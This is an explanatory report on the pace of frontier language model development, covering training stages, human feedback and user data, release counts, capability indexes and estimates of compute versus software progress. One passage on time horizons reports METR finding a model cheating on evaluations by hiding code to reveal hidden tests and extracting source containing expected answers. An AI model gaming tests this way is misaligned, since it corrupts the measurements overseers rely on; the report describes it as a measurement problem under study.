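# What sets the pace of frontier language model development, and the part played by human feedback and user data

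## How language models are trained, and three ways to measure the pace

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what should come next from patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete with each other and several other companies to offer the most capable one. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. A generation is a major numbered step, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a point release is a smaller step between generations, such as GPT-5.2.

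More chips, better training methods or better data might make language models improve faster. So might people. Companies hire some to judge the models' answers, while millions of others use the products and, in doing so, give evidence of what pleased or annoyed them. Each of these factors enters at a particular stage in making a model.

### From raw text to a finished model

Pre-training is the first stage of training. The developer feeds text to a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, start out random. At each position the network predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After trillions of predictions, the network can write grammatical text, recall many facts and write code in several programming languages.

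This stage uses text and chips on a scale that few organisations can afford. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text across the whole of training, from sources including web pages, licensed collections, code and physical texts. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Little is known about how developers divide their chips between pre-training and later stages. Gradient Updates, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found too little public data on the later stages to work out even a growth rate.

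Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. When given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. All the later training that turns it into a useful assistant is called post-training.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training mostly uses short passages and contains almost no examples of a model acting as an agent, that is, using tools and carrying out a task over many steps. Mid-training supplies some of what is missing. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, mid-trained one of NVIDIA's models on 500 billion tokens, then applied the same fine-tuning to versions with and without mid-training. The version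 with mid-training scored 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, and the version without it scored 60.7. Mid-training can use far fewer tokens than pre-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a small open model, lists 7.1 trillion tokens of pre-training and about 100 billion of mid-training, roughly one-seventieth as much.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers until it produces similar answers itself. People write some of these answers and existing models write others, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. When people write them, the main cost is paying for the time of writers who know the subject.

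Many requests have no single good answer to copy, and recognising a better reply is easier than writing one. So the developer has the model produce several answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is best. A record that the person preferred one answer to another is called a preference label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure for using these labels. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer (a later section gives the mathematics). The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Collecting the labels takes raters' time, and the scoring and training that follow take computing power.

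The last kind of training scores the model's output with a check instead of an opinion. A program can run code against its tests or compare a sum with the known result, and the outcome becomes the training score, known as a verifiable reward. Developers also build reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks with a grader attached, where the model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's reasoning models learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This training requires chips, because the model has to generate a great many attempts, and the time of the researchers and engineers who design tasks and graders.

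The order is not fixed, and developers mix the methods. Arcee, a smaller developer, used automatic checks wherever a task allowed them and a reward model elsewhere, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, notes that practitioners often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work with checkable outcomes. It also explains that reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts the model already makes occasionally, so it cannot help if the model never succeeds. This matters for pace because, on this account, the earlier stages limit what the later ones can achieve.

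The developer then tests the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it runs automated question sets and safety evaluations, and that experienced staff spend hours using the candidate model. If the candidate passes, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. Testing takes staff time and sometimes a lot of calendar time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of that model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards. A release date therefore marks when a company was willing to release a model, which can be some time after the model gained its abilities.

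### Why there are releases between generations

A developer saves a copy of the model at the end of each stage, and any later stage can start again from that copy. Instella-MoE's developers published several of these copies, including the pre-trained, mid-trained and preference-tuned models, so that outsiders can continue training from any of them. Within a company, saved copies let one base model support many products in succession. The company can repeat mid-training, fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and testing without repeating pre-training, which is required only for a new base model.

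In practice, developers repeat these stages constantly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers continually revise the preference data and reward models. Arcee released its large model as a "preview" before finishing post-training. The clearest case at a leading company is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the next year, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without giving it a new version number. Each update involved new post-training, often with many small adjustments that staff tested separately and then combined.

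Work on the next update can also begin before the current model is released. Two days before GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI mentioned large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra". But repeated post-training can take up chips that would otherwise be available for pre-training. Arcee ran its post-training on the same cluster of 2,048 chips it had used for pre-training.

Version numbers don't show which releases rest on a new base model. European Union rules require developers to publish a summary of each model's training data. In the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI declares that each model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. The natural reading is that both point releases had their own pre-training runs, although OpenAI doesn't state this directly in the declarations.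 The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has the same wording for what OpenAI markets as a new generation.

Whether GPT-5.6 involved new pre-training is less clear. It came in three variants, Luna, Sol and Terra. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, which assesses the summary for Luna, found no equivalent for the other two. One possible explanation is that Sol and Terra are later releases of a model that an earlier summary already covers, but there could be others. "Generation" and "point release" are best treated as naming terms that leave open whether a model had new pre-training, unless the developer has said.

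### Paid raters and users

"Human feedback" commonly refers to two very different things. One is the judgment of paid raters, whom a company hires directly or through a contractor to write, compare or grade answers for training. The other is user data, meaning the prompts, conversations, edits, ratings and other reactions that people leave in a product while using it for their own purposes.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first kind. The prompt is "How can I develop a habit of drawing daily?" One answer acknowledges that a daily habit can be hard to build and then offers help. The other begins by explaining that an AI language model cannot develop habits. The rater picks the first answer, and that choice goes into the training data, perhaps with a score and a reason.

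Now suppose someone who actually wants to draw asks a chatbot the same question and gets a ten-step plan. She replies, "I only have ten minutes on the train. Which of these would fit?" Nobody hired her and she has not compared any answers, but her reply shows that the plan was too long and why. Her reply is implicit feedback, because the developer has to infer that she was dissatisfied. Pressing the thumbs-down button would have been explicit feedback, a deliberate rating. Inferences from implicit feedback can be wrong because the same behavior can have different causes. If she had closed the window without replying, she might have given up on the answer, or she might have gone to draw.

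A rater follows instructions to compare two answers side by side but has no stake in either, while a user knows exactly what she needs but usually sees only one answer. Jin and colleagues also stress that the supply of labels grows with the labelling budget, whereas the supply of user reactions grows with use of the product. Any company with enough money can therefore commission more labels, but it needs many users to collect many reactions, so the two sources have different implications for who can move fast.

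Frontier developers use both human feedback and user data. Anthropic hires workers through data-work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. The EU's official form has a separate heading for user data, apart from private datasets and synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under that heading, Anthropic states for Claude Opus 5 that it may train on chats and coding sessions when users send feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agree. It adds that it may use data from its own employees' work with internal models, which is hard to classify because the employees are paid, but not to rate answers.

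User data can also shape a model without entering its training. When OpenAI runs an A/B test, users' reactions help decide whether it releases a candidate model. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training. A later section discusses the results.

### Measuring the pace

The simplest measure is releases per year. Announcements are public and dated, so anyone can count them, but the total depends on what qualifies as a release. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as released in September 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. That makes three releases in two months, but Anthropic presents only Opus 5.5 as its new leading model. A count by version number would also miss all five GPT-4o updates.

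A second measure is capability gained per year, which is the best score that any model has reached by the end of the year minus the best score at the start. It requires a scale that stays useful over time, but Epoch AI puts the useful life of a typical benchmark, or standard test, at one to three years before the top models score too close to full marks for it to separate them. Two scales are meant to avoid this problem.

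The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, giving more weight to success on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks, which puts old and new models on one scale even when no single benchmark covers both. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

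The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR, an evaluation organisation, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model on over a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes to do them. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

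The third measure is how long the top-scoring model keeps its lead before another model, from a rival or the same developer, passes it.

These measures can come apart. Take an invented industry in which record-setting models arrive at even intervals and capability is in points on an index like the ECI:

| | Releases | Releases that set a record | Points gained per record | Capability gained in the year | Average lead |
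|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 points | 4 months |
| Year 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 12 points | 2 months |
| Year 3 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 points | 4 months |

Between the first year and the second, the number of releases doubles, but capability gained per year stays the same. The developers have spread the same progress over more releases. Repeatable post-training makes this easy because a company can ship each improvement when it is ready instead of holding it for a bigger launch. The average lead also halves, so the pace looks faster on two of the three measures even though the frontier moves no faster. In the third year releases double again, but nine of the twelve are small, cheap models that set no record, and the other two measures are at their first-year levels.

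In any year, as in the table, the capability gained equals the number of record-setting releases multiplied by the average gain from each. The average lead, in months, is twelve divided by the number of those releases. A rise in record-setting releases is evidence of faster progress only if the average gain does not fall enough to offset it.

Real measurements are rougher than this. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and some notable models are never evaluated, so METR's record has gaps that a list of release dates doesn't have. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as new results come in, so published scores can shift slightly even for models with no new tests. A lead of a fraction of a point may therefore disappear later, so the third measure is the least stable of the three when the top models are close together.

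## How often new models are released and how much each adds

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The first gap was almost 29 months and the second was 13. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gain of about 24 points. Astra scored 166 two weeks after its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a gain of 16 points over GPT-5. The second gain was a third smaller than the first but took less than half the time, so the yearly gain rose from about 10 points to about 15.

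GPT-4's score is the shakiest of the three. Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026 lists about 200 models with dates, scores and margins of error, and its 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. That leaves room for a gain of anywhere from 8 to 12 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's 15 is above that range but has a margin of its own, so the gain probably did speed up, by an amount that is hard to pin down. (Astra came out too late for the September edition. Its step is still comparable, because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150.)

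The shorter gap is weaker evidence, because OpenAI decides what to call a generation. Its reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, or 16.5 points above GPT-4. That gain was slightly larger than Astra's gain over GPT-5. If OpenAI had named o1 "GPT-5" and Astra "GPT-6", both gaps would have been about 21 months, and generations would not have seemed to arrive faster. The yearly gain would still have risen, from about 9 points to about 14.

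Astra raised the record by about two points, not 16, because people could already use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the record-setting models of September 2024 to June 2026 gives 165.3 for Astra's launch date, so Astra scored about as expected from the point releases before it.

### How long a leader lasts

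GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by about a third of a point. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders between then and June 2026. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and o1 led the longest, at a little over three months.

Most of that change happened in 2024. In the September edition, the five most recent gaps between successive leaders averaged 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 41 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 then took the lead on 9 June and still held it on 1 September, 84 days later.

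Some of these leads are too small to mean much. When Fable 5 launched, the news site ProPakistani reported that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In the scores used for Epoch AI's study of leads, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in early July, Fable 5 trailed by 0.3 points. By September it led again, by 0.8. Epoch AI counts any difference as a lead, so its recalculations swapped the two models' order twice even though neither model had changed.

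A stricter rule counts a new leader only when it scores at least three points above the last one counted. Three points is roughly the margin of error on a recent leader's score. Under this rule, GPT-4 stays on top for 15 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Eight models qualify from that point to April 2026, with gaps of 84, 96, 120, 174, 65, 84 and 49 days between them. The median gap is twelve weeks, and the gaps do not shorten steadily. On a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the investor Tunguz found a typical gap of about three and a half months between jumps of three points or more since November 2025. The two indexes use different scales, so these results are only roughly comparable.

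More point releases followed in the autumn. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026), and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The names can again mislead, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from public release over safety concerns.

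Some of what these releases add doesn't show up on a capability index. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new Astra beats the old one by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Fable 5.2 is cheaper than its predecessor and up to 30% faster. These are the companies' own claims, but if they are roughly right, a customer could gain a good deal from a release that barely raised the record score.

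### Counting releases

Tallies of all new models show a much sharper increase than lists of the leading ones. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts four times as many language model releases from ten major developers in 2025 as in 2023. Software compiled the count from public trackers and Keenable doesn't vouch for the result, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures. The table compares Keenable's yearly totals with the leaders in Epoch AI's September edition.

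| | All releases (Keenable) | Releases that took the ECI lead | Average rise per new leader | Rise in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55 | 6 | 2.7 points | 16.5 points |
| 2025 | 84 | 7 | 1.8 points | 12.4 points |
| 2026, part-year | 55 (to 31 July) | 4 (to 1 September) | 1.9 points | 7.4 points |

Releases rose by half between 2024 and 2025, but the number of models that took the lead only went from six to seven, and the best score rose by less than it had in 2024. The 2024 gain was large because o1-mini and o1 added almost 13 points between them in the last four months of the year. The 2026 rate depends heavily on the cutoff date. The best score was rising at about 11 points a year up to 1 September, but including Astra, released two days later, raises the rate to around 15 or 16.

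Keenable also tracked the time between successive leaders, using a different index. Its average over five gaps fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The same average on the ECI was 58, 48 and 41 days at those dates. Leaders are replacing each other faster than in 2024 on both indexes, but the ninefold fall in Keenable's figure during 2025 seems to result from its choice of index.

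Counts of new models vary because sources use different catalogues and rules for inclusion. Tunguz finds about 20 new models a month from major developers since November 2025, with no upward trend, while Keenable's tally for the first seven months of 2026 averages about eight a month. Press reports also use their own criteria. Storyboard18's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates* (2025) described that model as Anthropic's third major release in two months, after Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. None of the three took the lead on the ECI. Opus 4.5 scored highest of them, but on release it was about three points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

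### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and searched for a date when the growth of the best score changed. It reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. It also reports that a similar search in METR's time-horizon data found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

The average of 8 points a year in the slow early period combines a large jump, up to and including GPT-4, with more than a year of almost no progress. In the September edition, the best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI also warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Something clearly changed in 2024, but "almost twice as fast" is a comparison with a period when progress was uneven and poorly measured.

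Epoch AI's later analysis does not use the pre-2023 scores. It fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models, beginning with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6. The reasoning line also starts between 4 and 5 points higher, so reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as faster improvement.

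Reasoning models are the obvious explanation and may well be the right one, but the timing fits only loosely, since April 2024 is five months before the first of them came out. Epoch AI also classes every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison ends there and can't show how fast the older kind would have improved since. Dates alone can't separate the effect of the new training method from that of other things that grew over the same period, such as spending on chips.

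The reasoning line closely fits the models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and Astra landed close to its extension. By that measure, the public frontier began advancing faster in 2024 and has kept the same pace since.

How much a single release adds also depends on the measure. Astra scores four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two perform similarly on Artificial Analysis's main index. On Epoch AI's mathematics version of the ECI, Astra scores a record 170. On the software engineering version, it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

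GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, depended heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. That score is too close to the maximum for the test to measure the pace of further progress.

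### Why the latest time horizons are unreliable

METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026, the estimated doubling time for recent models was about four months. METR then added much longer tasks and published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, puts the newest models' horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

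Small differences in doubling time have a large effect over a year. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three, every four months by eight, and every 3.6 months by ten.

The full title of METR's update ends with the words "getting harder to measure", referring to capabilities. One of several reasons to take that seriously is that it is harder to establish how long the newer tasks take people. METR built its original scale by timing people, but having skilled people spend weeks on tasks is slow and expensive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. If those estimates are too high, the time horizon based on them is also too high.

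Cheating also complicates the measurement of time horizons. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

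How METR counts cheating can change a model's estimated 50% horizon. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, solves it honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the 50% horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. Both of these rates put the horizon above 20 hours.

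Results also depend on which work the tasks represent. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) found something similar in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models tested on real Epoch AI tasks, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

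Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tasks with automatic grading are tidier than real work, and that OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI shows this. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that models could handle there at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend would imply. The data covers only four months at one company, and staff may give a model harder work as it improves, which would hold down the measured horizon. Still, he is right that the doubling time describes well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has shown that models are improving as quickly at the rest of the work.

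### Whether faster releases reveal self-improvement

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested that release dates might show whether AI was helping to build its successors, because companies where it was helping should release products and models more and more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted major releases at five companies. In the year to mid-2026, it found six at Anthropic, five at OpenAI, four at Google, two at DeepSeek and none at Meta. By its count, Anthropic's release rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled. It suggested that releases speed up because engineers use the current model's coding tool to write training and testing software for the next model, which then arrives sooner and makes a better tool.

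SwiftAlerts' count is inconsistent. It says it excludes point releases, but its examples of qualifying models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also lists no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, although Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark was about six points behind the leading model when it was released, while Llama 4, which SwiftAlerts does count, was almost twice as far behind the leader at its own release.

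As a check, the table below applies the same rule to every developer, using Epoch AI's September edition. The middle columns count the days between January and August on which a developer released at least one model that Epoch AI has scored. The last two columns show how much the developer's best score rose in the year to the end of August.

| Developer | Release days, 2025 | Release days, 2026 | Rise to August 2025 | Rise to August 2026 |
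|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 6 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| Google | 9 | 6 | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 9 | 19.4 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 3 | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| Meta | 2 | 3 | 4.1 | 22.1 |

Anthropic fits Mollick's description, but OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI had slightly fewer release days in 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and its best score rose less than it had the year before. Including Astra, which was released three days after the cut-off, would raise OpenAI's latest gain to 16, still less than the previous year's. Alibaba tripled its release days while its yearly gain fell. Meta, which SwiftAlerts describes as in decline, gained the most, though it started far behind and catching up is easier than leading.

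The table is also imperfect because Epoch AI doesn't score every model and may have started to cover some companies more fully. Differences of two or three points are also within the margin of error. Still, the claim that only Anthropic and OpenAI are speeding up doesn't hold under a different counting rule, so it can't support a conclusion about self-improvement. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to release models more often would produce the same curve.

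Public releases are an incomplete record of progress because companies also have models they haven't released. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on access to internal information. Zvi's commentary on it, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi adds that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump in 2026 and the rate otherwise didn't change. The acceleration becomes hard to dispute only when the unreleased models are included.

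That fits the straight line in Epoch AI's public data, so the line doesn't rule out an acceleration inside the companies. But an acceleration hasn't been established, because METR's figure covers one company and involves a good deal of subjective judgment, as Globaia notes. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

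## Statistical studies of how much compute, algorithms and data contribute

A developer can make a more capable model by putting more computing power into training, or by getting more out of the same computing power. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Software efficiency, A, is how much the developer gets from each operation compared with some earlier way of training. "Software" here covers better data as well as better algorithms. The product of the two is effective compute:

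E = A × C

If a new method reaches a given score with a third of the operations, A triples. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then reaches the score that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method.

Researchers usually divide the credit between compute and software on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points to an index like the ECI. Suppose compute (C) grows 5x a year and software efficiency (A) grows 3x. Effective compute (E) then grows 15x, and compute's share of the growth in log E is log 5 ÷ log 15, or 59%. If software efficiency grows 10x instead, effective compute grows 50x and compute's share drops to log 5 ÷ log 50, or 41%. Whether compute is the main driver therefore depends on A, which is much less certain than C. Outsiders can estimate C by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six, but they have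 to infer A from whatever improvement compute doesn't explain.

### Two ways to estimate software progress

The simpler method is to pick a score and track how much compute models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year.

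The estimated contribution of algorithms depends heavily on the score chosen as the target. An old design can often reach an easy score with more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little, whereas with a hard score they seem to have contributed almost everything. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that this choice alone could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate about tenfold.

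The method also needs several models with similar scores and known compute, and few exist. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this comparison implies fivefold software progress a month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

The second method is to fit an equation relating capability, compute and date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scale that underlies the ECI, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their equation is:

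capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models within a generation share a training recipe, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, which means ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points.

They then calculated b for the models that had led the field, excluding distilled models (those trained on another model's outputs), and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so their central estimate is that A grows 6x a year.

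Small changes in k change that estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. The estimate is 4x a year from the Llama 2 models and 20x from the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range across the three generations is 1x to 50x. The best available score was rising by about 0.55 points a year. Software accounted for a little over half of that rise at the central estimate, less than a fifth at the low end of the range, and about nine-tenths at the high end.

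In February 2026 Anson Ho, the study's lead author, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates. The main ones came from his own 2024 and 2025 studies, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The last column of the table below shows what each central estimate would imply if compute grew 5x a year.

| Estimate | Main method | Yearly growth in A | Range | Compute's share of growth in log E |
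|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Fitted equation | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 59% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted equation | 3x | 2x to 40x | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted equation | 6x | 1x to 50x | 47% |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed scores | 20x | 2x to 200x | 35% |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | Judgment | 10x | 2x to 50x | 41% |

Ho's best guess is higher than the estimates from his own studies because he tried to allow for post-training, which those studies mostly did not capture. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Compute's share would be 70% at the bottom of that range and 29% at the top. He is confident only that software efficiency grows "several times" a year, and he calls the evidence shoddy. The different methods all point to fast growth, but they use overlapping sets of models and benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker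 evidence than it seems.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates in October and arrived at about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The main estimate is of the compute needed to run a model at a given score, not to train it, so the lower figure doesn't refute Ho's. Tadepalli also uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, with a range of 31% to 71%. That range allows either compute or software to be the bigger driver.

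### When laboratories differ in quality

Ho's 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is false and that the error doesn't average out. Laboratories decide how much to spend on a training run after seeing how well their methods work in small tests, so software quality influences how much compute and data they use.

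The bias could go either way. If the laboratories with the best software also train on the most data, an analyst will attribute some of the gains from software to data, and so underestimate software progress. But if a laboratory with better software can lead without a huge dataset, while weaker rivals use more data to keep up, data will seem to help less than it does, and the analyst will overestimate software progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the estimate for a true rate of 45% a year was 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second.

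There is some evidence that Ho's 2024 study overestimated how fast data efficiency grows. In controlled experiments, where researchers vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent for the benefit of more data is about 0.37. In Ho's study it was about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. On Whitfill's figures, data efficiency that seemed to grow about 2.5x a year would have grown by about 10% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

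The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues avoids part of the problem by estimating k from models with the same recipe. But those models all came from one company, and changes in b still reflect both progress over time and differences between whichever laboratories were leading.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. To account for differences between developers, they predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from its developer as well as its training compute and release period. Ten times the compute increased the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

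They found that progress shared across the field had multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Nearly all of that gain had appeared by the middle period, and they measured no further gain in the last. They also found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much.

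Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. If efficiency tripled every year, a 41-fold gain would take more than three years. So Whitfill was right that equal software quality is a poor assumption, and even a fixed allowance for each developer leaves out a lot of the variation in efficiency.

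The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This estimate comes mainly from comparing the top-scoring models in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone would have raised the score by more than the actual improvement. GPT-4.5's lower efficiency compared with OpenAI's other models offset some of the gains from better software.

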